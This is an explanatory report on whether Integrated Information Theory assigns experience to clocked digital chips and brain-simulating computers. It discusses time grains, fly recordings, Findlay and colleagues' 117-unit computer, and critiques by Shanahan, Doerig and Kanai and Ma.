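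Some of the studies in White's review link perception to the brain's own timing. People with a faster alpha rhythm, an oscillation of about ten cycles per second, were better at telling two flashes from one. In another experiment, two tones could make a single flash look like two, and slowing the alpha rhythm with brain stimulation lengthened the interval over which this illusion occurred. These findings are closer to the evidence required to support IIT than a perceptual threshold alone, but an alpha cycle lasts about 100 milliseconds, not 30. In another experiment White cites, a slower rhythm predicted whether people saw apparent motion. This suggests that these rhythms affect particular visual processes and do not set a grain for experience as a whole.

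### Integrated information in fly brains

Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, looked for the second number. They used electrical recordings from 15 sites across the brains of 13 fruit flies, awake and under anaesthesia. They calculated the older Φ from IIT 3.0 instead of φs. Because this calculation is slow, they treated each pair of sites as a separate system. They counted a site as on when its voltage was above its median, and built each transition table from observed changes, without setting the states themselves.

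They lengthened the time step in two ways. The "skipping" method compared the state at one moment with the state a certain number of milliseconds later. The "downsampling" method first averaged the voltage over blocks of that length. On simulated data, where two units influenced each other after a delay of ten time steps, both methods gave the highest Φ at ten steps. They also did so when the delay varied randomly between nine and eleven steps, and when a third interacting unit was left out of the analysis.

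The fly recordings gave no such peak. With skipping, Φ was highest at the shortest time steps, and with downsampling it was highest at the longest. The same was true under anaesthesia, although Φ was lower overall. Leung and Tsuchiya then divided the waking values by those under anaesthesia to try to cancel distortions common to both. With skipping, this ratio peaked at roughly five milliseconds, according to a fitted curve. With downsampling, it was highest at the shortest steps.

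The five-millisecond peak is weak evidence for IIT's prediction. According to the theory, experience has the grain at which integrated information is highest, which could easily differ from the grain at which anaesthesia reduces it most. The peak also depends on the method. Leung and Tsuchiya note that five milliseconds lies between the few milliseconds a signal takes to travel between neurons and the roughly 18 milliseconds of the fastest flicker a fly's eye can follow, but almost any result in that range would have seemed plausible. The lack of a peak in Φ itself is only weak evidence against the theory, because pairs of electrodes that each sum the activity of many neurons may be too crude to show one.

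Other studies of integrated information in brains were not designed to find a time grain. *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila* analysed the same kind of fly recordings with a time step of four milliseconds. *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* used electrodes on the brains of six people and a substitute measure, Φ*, with time steps from 1.5 to 12 milliseconds, so it could not have found a peak at 30 milliseconds.

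### From brains to machines

Even if 30 milliseconds is right for people, it would not be the grain of a machine, because it reflects the speed of neurons and synapses. The rule that experience has the grain at which φs is highest might still apply to machines. The perceptual studies do not test this rule, because they do not measure integrated information. The fly study measures a relative of φs, but nobody knows whether flies have experience or, if they do, what its time grain is.

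A stronger test would check whether the two numbers change together, for example by comparing species with faster and slower vision. If integrated information peaked at shorter time steps in animals with faster vision, that would support the rule itself and give some reason to apply it to hardware. This result still wouldn't be decisive, because faster neurons could lower both numbers without either explaining the other.

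## On a clocked chip, which time step would count?

If IIT's rule about time grains applies to machines, a chip's grain should depend on the speed of its own parts. Those parts work at several speeds at once, and each speed suggests a different time step.

### Gates, registers and the clock

A transistor is a switch that passes or blocks current depending on a control voltage. A logic gate consists of a few transistors, and its output depends on its inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. When an input changes, the output takes a short time to settle, called the propagation delay. Delays add up along a chain of gates, and because some chains are longer than others, an output can briefly take wrong values before it reaches the right one.

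Clocked chips use registers to avoid acting on these wrong values. A register is a row of one-bit memory cells, each of which keeps its value by feeding it back to itself. Every register receives a clock signal that alternates between low and high at a steady rate. At each tick, the registers store the outputs of the gates in front of them and hold those values until the next tick, even if the outputs change. Designers make the interval between ticks longer than the slowest chain of gates takes to settle, so the registers store only settled values.

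A program's instructions describe what happens to the registers. In the simple machine described in *Stored-Program Computers*, a university text, the instruction "mul Ra Rb Rc" multiplies the contents of registers Rb and Rc and puts the product in Ra. A programmer can ignore the intermediate values in the gates, but that convenience doesn't justify ignoring them when calculating φs in IIT.

The table gives typical durations for each candidate. A nanosecond is a billionth of a second, and a picosecond is a thousandth of a nanosecond.

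| Candidate time step | Typical duration | How many fit into 30 ms |
|---|---|---|
| One transistor switches | about 1 picosecond | 30 billion |
| One gate's output settles | about 10 picoseconds | 3 billion |
| One clock cycle at 1 GHz | 1 nanosecond | 30 million |
| One instruction | 1 to 100 nanoseconds, longest if the data comes from main memory | 300,000 to 30 million |
| One step of a simulated brain | 0.1 to 1 millisecond of simulated time | 30 to 300 |

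The last row is in simulated time, but IIT's grain refers to the time the hardware takes. A computer may need a microsecond or an hour to compute one millisecond of a simulated brain's activity.

A chip with a grain of one clock cycle would go through 30 million updates in one update of a human brain. Its speed would give it no advantage in a comparison of grains, because φs measures causal power over a single update, however long that update is. A gate that updates a hundred times while a register updates once does not get a higher φs for the extra updates.

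### Tononi and Koch's conjecture

Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed an answer in *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) and reworded it slightly in the published version of 2015. They imagined a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They argued that to find out what such a machine experiences, one should analyse its real physical components, such as its transistors, and find the scale at which Φ is highest. They suspected that the computer "would likely not form a large complex" and expected it to break down into many tiny complexes with a low Φ, at the fast time scale of its clock.

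Their reason was that digital circuits have a small fan-in (the number of inputs to a gate) and fan-out (the number of other gates it drives). A gate usually has two to four inputs, while a neuron in the cortex has thousands. In 2014, this explained only why the computer would break into pieces, but in 2015 Tononi and Koch also used it to explain why causal power would be highest at the clock's time scale.

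Neither version includes a calculation for a chip. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique, therefore describes the claim as a hypothesis. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) still said only that a computer would "likely" break down into many parts, whatever software it ran. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) then analysed a very basic computer made of simple logical units.

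Fan-in depends on the time step, which weakens the argument from fan-in. When a chip adds two 64-bit numbers, the top bit of the sum can depend on all 128 input bits. Each gate along the way has only a few inputs, but the memory cell that stores the top bit has 128 over a full clock cycle. Small fan-in therefore describes gates over one gate delay, and using it to show that the fast grain is the one that counts comes close to assuming the answer. Small fan-in also does not guarantee that a circuit will break into pieces, since a large grid of gates can have a high φs even if each gate connects only to its neighbours.

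Another argument in *Consciousness* gives the conjecture better support. Tononi and Koch point out that a network in which signals run in only one direction cannot belong to a complex. Its first layer gets all its input from outside and its last layer has no effect on the rest, so neither can be part of a complex. The same reasoning then rules out the remaining layers in turn. The gates between two registers form such a network. Over a few gate delays, the only loops are the small ones inside each memory cell. Larger loops run through the registers and close only when a clock tick lets new values in. One would therefore expect only very small complexes at the time scale of a chip's gates, and larger ones only at time steps of at least a clock cycle. Tononi and Koch do not distinguish these two time scales, which differ by a factor of 100 in the table above.

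In an endnote to their conjecture, Tononi and Koch discuss three other machines. One is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It could mimic any digital computer, and they write that its causal power would then reside in the moving head. The example illustrates that complicated software can run on hardware in which very little happens at any one moment. But we can infer little from it about ordinary chips, because IIT holds that two machines can do the same thing and have different causal power.

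Tononi and Koch also say in the endnote that a neuromorphic model of the brain, built directly in hardware, might one day approach a human level of consciousness. Their conjecture is therefore about how computers are organised, not about silicon as such.

The third machine is the Internet. Suppose that each connected computer counts as one unit that is either on or off, and is more likely to be on when it receives more "on" signals. Tononi and Koch think such a network could in principle have a high Φ, although the real Internet does not work like this. If they are right, transistors that form only tiny complexes at a fast grain could belong to a huge one at a slower grain. The 2026 rules of Marshall and colleagues make this harder, because each computer would have to be maximally irreducible within. A computer that broke down into memory cells, each with a higher φs than the whole, would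 fail this test. The same obstacle applies to any slow, large-scale complex within a single chip.

### A worked example with two registers

The following example does not come from the literature. It applies the 2026 rules by hand to a circuit of six micro units, all of which update together:

- A and B are one-bit registers.
- P and Q are buffers, gates that pass on their input one update later. P copies A, and Q copies B.
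- The last two units form a counter that runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then starts again. Nothing else in the circuit affects it.

The counter acts as a clock. When it reads 3, at the next update A takes the value of Q and B takes the value of P. Otherwise, the registers keep their values. At τ = 1, the dependencies are as follows.

| Unit | Next state if the counter reads 0, 1 or 2 | Next state if the counter reads 3 |
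|---|---|---|
| A | A's present value | Q's present value |
| B | B's present value | P's present value |
| P | A's present value | A's present value |
| Q | B's present value | B's present value |
| Counter | one higher | 0 |

If nobody interferes with the circuit, the dependencies over four updates are much simpler. A's next value is B's present value, and B's next value is A's present value. Someone who looked only once per cycle would see two registers swap their contents each time.

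**At the grain of one update,** no group of two or more units has a φs above zero. The swap takes only one update in four, so at any moment the registers simply keep their values in the last update, the next one, or both. During such an update, A and B don't influence each other, and the buffers receive signals but send none that matter. This makes either the cause score or the effect score zero, so φs is zero too. Adding the counter doesn't raise φs, because the counter takes no input from the other units. Its own two bits don't form an integrated pair either, because the low bit affects the high bit but not the other way round.

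A single register can have a higher φs. When the counter reads 1 or 2, the register has just kept its value and is about to keep it again, so its φs under the 2023 formula is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. Its φs is zero when the counter reads 0, because the register has just taken a value from outside, and when the counter reads 3, because the register is about to take one.

If A and B are macro units at the grain of four updates, and the state of each is its latest micro state, then the buffers and the counter are background units. The rules for finding B's next macro state then keep some connections and replace others with noise.

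| Connection | What happens to it when calculating B's next state |
|---|---|
| B to itself, P to B, counter to B | Stays intact |
| A to P | Stays intact if P belongs to A's share of the background |
| A to itself | Becomes noise |
| Q to A, counter to A | Becomes noise |
| Between the counter's two bits | Stays intact if both bits belong to the same register's share |

The third row has the largest consequences. A register holds its value through a connection to itself, and the rules remove all inputs to A, including this one. In the calculation, A passes its present state to P at the first update and is random from then on, whereas the real register would keep its value until the swap.

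The buffers can carry only signals that leave a register after the calculation begins. P's initial value is part of the background, which the investigator leaves in its actual state. If B takes that value, the rules do not count this as an effect of A's present state, even though the value came from A one update earlier.

The counter must belong to one of the registers. If it belonged to neither, all its inputs would become noise, and after one update it would show a random number. Even in the most favourable case below, the chance that B takes A's value at the right moment and then keeps it would be only 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, or about 14%. If the counter is in A's share, it keeps counting correctly and B can still read it. Giving it to B works equally well, so nothing in the circuit favours either choice.

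The sliding window can end at any point in the counter's cycle, and the result depends on where it ends.

| Counter when the window ends | When B takes a new value | What B receives | Does A affect B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the fourth update | Noise, because A has lost its value | No |
| 1 | At the third update | Noise, because A has lost its value | No |
| 2 | At the second update | A's present state, by way of P | Yes |
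| 3 | At the first update | What P already contained | No |

The same is true of B's effect on A. It is also true of causes, because the previous window ended four updates earlier, when the counter showed the same number. So the two registers form an integrated pair only when the counter reads 2, which is a quarter of the time. This is odd, because the circuit does the same thing throughout: whatever the counter reads, A's present value will be in B four updates later. (When Tononi and Koch wrote their article, they thought of experience as a series of snapshots that do not overlap. On that view, snapshots four updates apart would all fall at the same point in the cycle, but the theory would need a reason to choose that point.)

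The length of the path between the registers matters too. With two buffers in each direction instead of one, the signal gets through only when the counter reads 1. With no buffers it must read 3, and with three buffers it must read 0. But when the counter reads 0 or 3, a register alone has a φs of zero and so cannot be a macro unit. The pair therefore never qualifies with no buffers or with three. This last result might change in a more detailed model, since a real memory cell contains several gates.

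With one buffer in each direction, these two macro units are integrated only at a time step of four updates. At any other time step, either the causes and effects fall at different points in the cycle, or a second swap replaces A's value with noise. In that sense the clock cycle is special, as Tononi and Koch's conjecture would suggest.

But the pair's φs also has to exceed that of each single register, which is 1 at the finest grain when the counter reads 2. Cutting one connection between the macro units causes a loss of 1, and cutting both causes a loss of 2. The loss per connection is the same, so the pair's φs is 1 or 2 depending on how the tie is broken. The tie disappears if one register is slightly less reliable than the other. Suppose that after a full cycle, A has the correct value with probability 0.98 and B with probability 0.99. The pair's score for effects is then 0.98 × 0.99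 × log₂(0.98/0.5), or about 0.94. A single register scores at least 0.95 because it only has to complete one update without an error.

With this small amount of noise, the single registers therefore have the highest φs, at the finest grain. The circuit breaks into tiny pieces, as Tononi and Koch expected, but the grain that counts is one gate update, not one clock cycle. That need not be true of a larger chip. A single two-state unit can never have a φs above 1, but a large group of registers that strongly affect one another could, and its signals would need a full cycle to travel between registers. The example also uses only one mapping from micro to macro states, and others might give a higher φs.

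### Why a shared clock does not unite the registers

On a real chip, the clock signal reaches every register, and they all change together. This synchrony alone does not bind them into a single whole. Suppose two registers have no connection between them and each flips its value at every tick. They would stay in step, but if someone changed the value of one, the other would keep flipping as before.

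IIT gives the same answer whether one counts the clock as part of the system or as background. If the clock is part of the system, φs is zero, because the clock drives the registers but receives nothing back from them. If it is background, one calculates the probabilities for each register's next state separately and then multiplies them, which removes any correlation due only to a common source, such as a shared clock.

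The clock is still necessary, because if it stopped, no register would take in a new value, and so no register could affect another. The heart, which Tononi and Koch list among the background conditions for human consciousness, has a similar role. It has to keep beating, but it is not part of what is conscious.

The clock could be a small complex of its own. Many chips generate their clock signal with a ring of gates, each driving the next. Because the gates form a loop, they could have a φs above zero, separately from the registers the clock drives.

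Some chips also let their data influence the timing. To save power, they block the clock signal to idle parts of the chip, and the contents of certain registers determine when this happens. Those registers therefore affect when others update, so a loop can run through the circuit that blocks the signal. The source of the clock signal remains outside that loop because it keeps ticking at the same rate whether or not the signal is blocked.

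## Why do the theory's authors deny that a computer simulating a brain shares its experience?

A clocked chip can run a program that simulates a brain neuron by neuron, but IIT's proponents deny that it would share the brain's experience. They reject computational functionalism, which holds that a faithful enough simulation would have that experience. They support their position with a general argument about simulation and, since 2024, with a calculation for one small computer.

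### A simulated cause is not a cause

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch compare experience with mass. A giant star bends space-time, but a computer simulating the star bends it no more than when running any other program, because the simulated star's mass is only a number in memory. They take the same view of causal power. When a simulated neuron "fires", a stored number changes, and the processor, not the simulated neuron, changes the numbers that follow. A program could calculate the Φ of the simulated brain and print a huge value, but the 2014 version of *Consciousness* calls this a simulated Φ, which would describe the brain and not the machine.

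They credit John Searle with a similar point. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and argued that following the rules doesn't amount to understanding.

In *What we are is more than what we do*, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi argue from an example in vision. A person can fix her eyes on a single dot on a blank screen, and a motorized camera can fix on it too. But the person also sees an extended space around the dot, full of places that lie next to or inside one another, and nothing in the camera system need correspond to that space. Albantakis and Tononi conclude that we can learn little about a system's experience from the function it performs. They also write that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

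The comparison with a star persuades only those who already think that experience resembles mass. Some things survive simulation, since a simulated calculator really does add. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) points out that anyone can measure the effects of gravity and rain from outside, while experience is accessible only to the one who has it, so the analogy doesn't settle the matter. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, add that simulated water can make a simulated body float, so it plays the role of water within the simulation. If experience depends on such roles, it doesn't matter that the computer stays dry.

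Tononi and Koch do not rely on the comparison with a simulated star, however, because the physical computer is just as real as the brain. Under their theory, only the computer's own causes count, not those the simulation describes. In principle, a computer running a brain simulation could have a structure like the brain's, but only an analysis of its circuits could show whether it does.

### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

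Findlay and colleagues carried out such an analysis in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They compared a small target system with a basic stored-program computer that simulates it. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, so they can be changed without rewiring the machine. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), a prize essay by four of the same researchers, summarises the design and results.

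The target has four two-state units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units, organised as follows.

| Part of the computer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′ | Hold the present state of the simulated system |
| Program and instruction registers | Store the target's TPM |
| Multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs | Combines the simulated state with the stored TPM to find the next state |
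| Buffers | Hold the next state until the data registers can take it |
| Clock and frequency dividers | Determine when the data registers change |

A frequency divider turns a fast regular signal into a slower one. The computer needs the slower signals because it takes eight updates to work out one step of the simulation. The data registers keep showing the old state until the clock lets the new values in. The registers' contents, recorded once every eight updates, match the target's states for as long as both systems run. In this sense, the computer and the target are functionally equivalent.

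For a system of four units that each follow a fixed rule, the table of next states has 16 rows, one for each state, with four bits in each row. Changing those 64 bits makes the computer simulate a different system, without any change in its wiring.

Marshall and colleagues report the following results at the micro grain.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Is the whole system a complex? | Yes | No, its φs is 0 |
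| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for a system of its size | At most 6 in each complex |

The results for the computer hold across its different states. According to IIT, each of its 24 complexes would have a minimal experience, but none of these would be the target's experience.

Findlay and colleagues then replaced the target with four units, W, X, Y and Z, that implement Rule 110. Under this rule, the next state of each cell in a row depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The rule is famous because a long enough row can carry out any computation. The new target had a substantially different structure of distinctions and relations from the previous one. The computer, now running the new program, still broke up into complexes with few distinctions and few relations.

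The computer does the same thing as the system it simulates but has a different causal structure, and that structure stays much the same when a second program makes the computer do something else. If the structure had changed with the program, one could have argued that it reflected the simulated system in some distorted form. Instead, it seems to reflect how the computer is built.

### Why coarser grains don't rescue the computer

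A functionalist will object to using the micro grain. The machine was built to take one simulated step every eight updates, so the natural description has four units, P′ to S′, and a time step of eight updates. At that grain, its observed behaviour is identical to the target's.

Marshall and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't help. The units that IIT would identify in the computer do not match the simulated units, and bottlenecks in the architecture prevent the computer from forming a complex with high Φ. They refer to *Intrinsic units* for the details. They report no value of φs for the computer at a coarser grain.

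The noise rules in that paper explain, at least in outline, why the analysis cannot reproduce the target. P′, R′ and S′ can influence Q′ only through the multiplexer, so the analysis must let signals from all three pass. If the multiplexer belongs to the macro unit built around P′, its inputs become noise when one calculates the next state of Q′, and R′ and S′ lose their influence on Q′. If the multiplexer is instead a background unit assigned to P′, it keeps its inputs from P′ and from P′'s share of the background, but those from the other three registers become noise. So no assignment allows all four registers to influence one another through shared machinery.

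A designer could remove this obstacle by giving each register its own multiplexer and its own copy of the table. Each register, together with its multiplexer and table, would then have to pass the test for a macro unit. That is hard because the long table is only read and is never affected by the rest. But the machine would still be digital and have a clock.

The 117 units can go through 2⁹³⁶ sequences of states in eight updates, too many to check every alternative by brute force. The claim about coarser grains is therefore based on an argument from the architecture, while the 24 complexes come from a calculation.

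### Does the verdict come from timing or from wiring?

The computer differs from its target in both speed and organisation, so its slow, clocked operation might be what breaks it up. Two examples invented for this report help separate these factors. Both use noise-free units and the 2023 formula.

In the first example, two switches copy each other's previous state. As with the two registers in the earlier circuit, φs is 1 or 2, depending on how one breaks a tie between cuts. Inserting seven copying units into each of the two lines makes a signal take eight updates to cross, as in the computer, and turns the system into a ring of sixteen units. Cutting the ring into two arcs still loses one or two bits, so φs is the same as for the original pair. No smaller set of these units has a φs above zero, because signals would run through it in only one direction. The whole ring is therefore a complex,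 however long it is, which shows that a delay of eight updates doesn't break up a system by itself.

The second example has a bottleneck instead of delays. Suppose there are ten units, all on, and each turns on only if the other nine were all on. If noise replaces one signal, the unit that receives it has only an even chance of staying on, a loss of one bit. Any cut must sever at least nine connections, so φs is at least 9. Now suppose two such groups are linked by a single connection in each direction, so that one unit in each group turns on only if a particular unit in the other group was also on. All twenty units can influence one another, some only indirectly. But separating the groups severs only one or two real connections and loses only one or two bits, which makes the link by far the weakest place in the system. The φs of the twenty units is therefore at most 2, while that of each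 group alone is at least 9. The two groups are separate complexes, and the link between them belongs to neither.

Marshall and colleagues use "bottleneck" to mean a central component or pathway through which the parts of a system have to act on one another, and faster parts would not widen it.

Timing still matters in the computer, because an ordinary clock makes φs zero for any candidate system that contains it, and the registers ignore their inputs for most of each cycle. But even if one treats the clock as background, the remaining units do not form one large complex. The theory's denial therefore seems to rest mostly on the wiring, in particular on the use of a few shared parts to implement many simulated connections. This sharing also tends to slow the computer, since a shared part often has to serve the simulated units one at a time.

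In a separate argument from January 2026, which does not use φs, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that timing is decisive because the ingredients of a conscious state must occur together. Suppose that an experience requires two processes, A and B. On hardware that performs one operation at a time, both may occur within a given period but never at the same moment. The fact that each occurs at some time doesn't imply that they occur together, so the argument depends on whether experience really requires simultaneity. It also depends on what counts as an ingredient. The data registers in Findlay and colleagues' computer hold all four simulated values at once, even though the computer needs eight updates to produce the next four. Sequential hardware can satisfy the requirement if a stored value is enough, but often can't if the ingredients must be active processes.

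### From 117 units to real computers

Findlay and colleagues make fairly modest claims in their summary. They say that, according to IIT, two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, and that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even our neurons, without replicating our experience. Given IIT, one example is enough to prove the first claim, and the 117-unit machine provides it, whatever other computers may be like.

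Marshall and colleagues argue that one could in principle extend the same computer to any size and the features that fragment it would remain. They conclude that standard digital computer architectures do not give rise to consciousness. They limit this conclusion to classical machines with a modular design and propose to repeat the study on a model of a neuromorphic computer.

The extension is plausible for a larger copy of the same design. More memory and a bigger multiplexer would let the machine simulate a bigger target, but all the simulated interactions would still go through the central machinery. One would have to check that no large complex forms inside the multiplexer or the memory, but such a complex is unlikely because signals flow one way through most of these circuits.

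Going from there to the computers people use is a bigger step. A modern processor has several cores working in parallel, and a graphics chip has thousands of arithmetic units. These parts exchange data over on-chip networks with many paths, and the circuits that manage memory and traffic contain plenty of feedback. Such a machine still has bottlenecks, but more than one. Nobody has calculated its largest complex, which might be a piece of control circuitry with no resemblance to a brain, and might also be much larger than anything in the 117-unit machine.

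The small machine may not be typical. It has 117 two-state units, which gives it about 10³⁵ possible states, far too many to list in a table. Marshall and colleagues explain that bottlenecks allow computational shortcuts, and that systems without bottlenecks require the full calculation. They also attribute their result to the bottlenecks. This doesn't make the result wrong, but the method would have had trouble with a computer that lacked bottlenecks and might therefore have been an exception.

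Even if a large chip contained a complex with a high Φ, this would not show that functionalism is true. The circuits would determine the complex's structure, and the complex would have the simulated brain's experience only if that structure matched the brain's. The Rule 110 comparison gives some reason to doubt that changing the software could produce such a match.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

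This all assumes that IIT is the right theory. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* that IIT's conclusion about simulated brains is a reason to doubt the theory. He adapts a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers made popular, in which electronic equivalents gradually replace a person's neurons.

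In Shanahan's version, tiny robots attach to the neurons. Each robot sends a neuron's inputs to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and returns the output. Once the computer is simulating two connected neurons, it simulates their connection too. The physical feedback loops in the brain therefore disappear one by one, and eventually all of the person's thinking takes place in a conventional computer. By assumption, the person's behaviour never changes.

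Shanahan considers whether the person's consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade gradually or persist throughout. Functionalists expect it to persist, and he takes Tononi and Koch to be committed to fading. But IIT also allows sudden changes. Tononi and Koch predict in *Consciousness* that cooling the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain would at some point abruptly split one consciousness into two. During a gradual replacement, the remaining biological neurons could at first still form a complex, with the simulated ones as background. The complex would shrink or break apart as more neurons were replaced. In every case, the person would keep insisting that nothing had changed.

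Shanahan imagines that the person is Tononi, who does not know about the procedure. "Twin Tononi", the fully simulated result, still defends IIT and still says that his own consciousness is the one thing he cannot doubt. Then he sees a scan of his inactive brain. He could refuse to believe the scan, conclude that he is not conscious, or give up his opposition to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would choose the last, because his reasons for believing in his own consciousness match the original Tononi's step by step. Defenders of IIT have to say that Twin Tononi would be mistaken.

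Shanahan also imagines someone offering Tononi $10,000 to become Twin Tononi for a while, be tortured in that state, and then return to his biological brain with no memory of it. According to IIT, nobody would suffer, so the money should be easy to earn. Shanahan suspects that even the theory's most dedicated and impoverished supporter would refuse.

The wager is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who was 95% sure of IIT could sensibly refuse $10,000 to avoid a 5% chance of being tortured. Refusal would show that people are not certain of the theory, but few people are certain of any theory of consciousness.

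The argument about self-knowledge is more serious. When Tononi says that he is conscious, the firing of his neurons produces the words, and the value of Φ in his brain plays no separate part. A simulation with a much lower Φ would produce the same words by corresponding steps. Shanahan describes a system that could legitimately report its own Φ because it would examine its own wiring and calculate the value. A digital replacement of that system would correctly report that its Φ was low. The human brain makes no such calculation, so Shanahan asks why Tononi should be any more entitled to say he is conscious than his simulation is.

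Proponents of IIT can answer that a person knows she is conscious because she has the experience, without inferring it from her own reports. They can also explain why human reports are usually reliable. Tononi and Koch argue in *Consciousness* that evolution favours integrated brains, since these fit more functions into a limited number of neurons and connections. When simple simulated creatures evolved to find their way through mazes, their integrated information rose as they became better adapted. If intelligence and integration go together in evolved animals, an evolved animal that says it is conscious probably is. On this view, a computer that copies the animal's behaviour would make the same reports without the experience that normally accompanies them.

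This explains how Twin Tononi could be wrong, but he would still write down the same axioms for IIT as Tononi, with the same conviction and after the same reflection. So the written arguments for the axioms cannot by themselves show that their author has any experience to describe. This won't trouble someone who thinks first-person certainty needs no such support. Shanahan suggests keeping integrated information as a scientific measure, dropping the claim about what consciousness ultimately is, and waiting to see how people come to regard human-level AI when they live with it.

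### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, use a similar idea to attack IIT's scientific status. They direct the argument at all "causal structure theories", which hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system are connected, particularly on feedback.

Unfolding replaces feedback with extra hardware. Kanai and Ma give an example with two memory cells, x and y, and an input u. At each update, x takes the old value of y, while y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1, and 0 otherwise. The machine's output is x. The table shows what happens if both cells start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1.

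| Time | Input u | x (the output) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 |

The recurrent machine uses the same two cells on every row, while the unfolded machine has a separate unit for each of the eight entries in the last two columns. The units for each time drive those for the next, and no signal goes back. Both machines give the same output for any three inputs. Under IIT, however, x and y in the recurrent machine have a φs above zero, while the φs of the unfolded machine is zero.

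Unfolding thus converts steps in time into layers in space, which makes the network much larger. Unfolding a network that updates every millisecond for one hour would take 3.6 million copies of it. This doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that unfolding be possible in principle.

Doerig and colleagues note that experiments on consciousness rely on what people say or do. They argue that for any participant, there could be an unfolded system that would say and do the same. If these reports are good evidence of experience, the unfolded system is conscious and theories like IIT are false. If they are not, no experiment that relies on them can support such theories. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science.

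IIT's proponents accept that unfolded systems are possible. Tononi and Koch had already written in *Consciousness* that a network without feedback could behave exactly like a human being for a limited time and would be a "perfect" zombie. Albantakis and Tononi cite a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes that a system can generally carry out any computation without feedback. They regard these systems as further proof that the same behaviour can occur with or without experience.

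They reply that one should first test a theory on healthy adults, who know that they are conscious and whose reports we have good reason to believe. If it succeeds, one can then apply it to patients, animals and machines, whose behaviour is a less reliable guide. Nobody has an unfolded brain, so the possibility of one gives no reason to distrust an ordinary person's report. Similarly, a physician can trust a thermometer even though someone could build a fake one that shows the same numbers.

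The reply works for experiments in which causal structure and brain activity change together, as they do under anaesthesia. It is less convincing for predictions that only IIT makes. One of these, which Marshall and colleagues repeat, is that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire. Suppose someone disabled neurons that would have stayed silent for the next few seconds anyway. IIT predicts that the person's experience would change, but the rest of the brain would do exactly what it would have done, so the person would give the same report. In such a case, the unfolding argument applies to an ordinary human brain, not only to unusual machines.

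A defender could say that such a prediction is supported indirectly by the theory's success elsewhere, as happens in other sciences. The argument therefore doesn't put all of IIT outside science, though it does limit how directly anyone could confirm the theory's claims about systems that differ in wiring but not in behaviour, including its claim about a simulated brain.

### A functionalism that looks inside the machine

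Kanai and Ma accept IIT's claim that matching behaviour is not enough for experience, but they reject its conclusion about simulation. They defend "intrinsic computational functionalism", the view that experience depends on the computation a system carries out through its own causal organisation. A computation counts only if its states are real distinctions in the machine, so that changing one changes what happens next, rather than labels an observer has assigned for convenience.

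The two-cell machine shows what this adds to ordinary functionalism. In the recurrent version, an experimenter can hold y at 1 by interfering with one component. In the unfolded version, she would have to interfere with a different unit for each moment. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two machines have different internal organisations despite identical outputs. A lookup table that stores an answer for every possible history of inputs fails the same test, as does a device that plays back a recording. A machine with two clocked registers that follow the original rule passes, even if it is a simulation of something else.

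Their central theorem states that if experience depends only on this kind of organisation, then any system that fully shares the organisation shares the experience. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem is meant to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who denies experience to a simulation has to name the organisation it lacks.

IIT's proponents say the computer lacks the brain's irreducible cause–effect power. Kanai and Ma object to starting the analysis from hardware elements, which they regard as an outsider's choice. They suggest that a system's own units might be combinations of elements, such as mixtures in which each element contributes to several units. They partly overlook how flexible IIT has become, because the rules in *Intrinsic units* already let an investigator build macro units from almost any function of the hardware's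 states. But those rules do not let two units share a constituent, which excludes the mixtures Kanai and Ma describe. A conventional computer uses the same parts to simulate many neurons, so whether units may share constituents directly affects the verdict on whether it shares the brain's experience.

In their other answer, Kanai and Ma leave open that a system could be conscious at several grains, contrary to exclusion. A simulation could then support an experience at its own coarse grain whatever its transistors were doing. They don't claim to refute exclusion, only that whether a simulation is conscious depends on it. They are partly right, because without exclusion, 24 tiny complexes at the micro grain would no longer rule out a larger one at a coarser grain. But the larger one would still need a φs above zero under rules that treat the shared multiplexer as described above, so dropping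 exclusion alone would not be enough to give the simulation an experience at that grain.

Grain is also a problem for Kanai and Ma, who admit that a system can have several legitimate descriptions at different scales and that they have no principle for choosing among them. The computer described by Findlay and colleagues shows that the problem extends to time scales. Suppose an experimenter flips P′ just after the computer has worked out the next state. The buffers already hold the new values, which overwrite P′ at the next tick, so the flip does not affect the simulation. If she flips P′ before the computer reads it, the simulation continues as the target would after the same change. The computer therefore responds to interventions like its target only if one uses a time step of eight updates and starts counting at the right point in the cycle.

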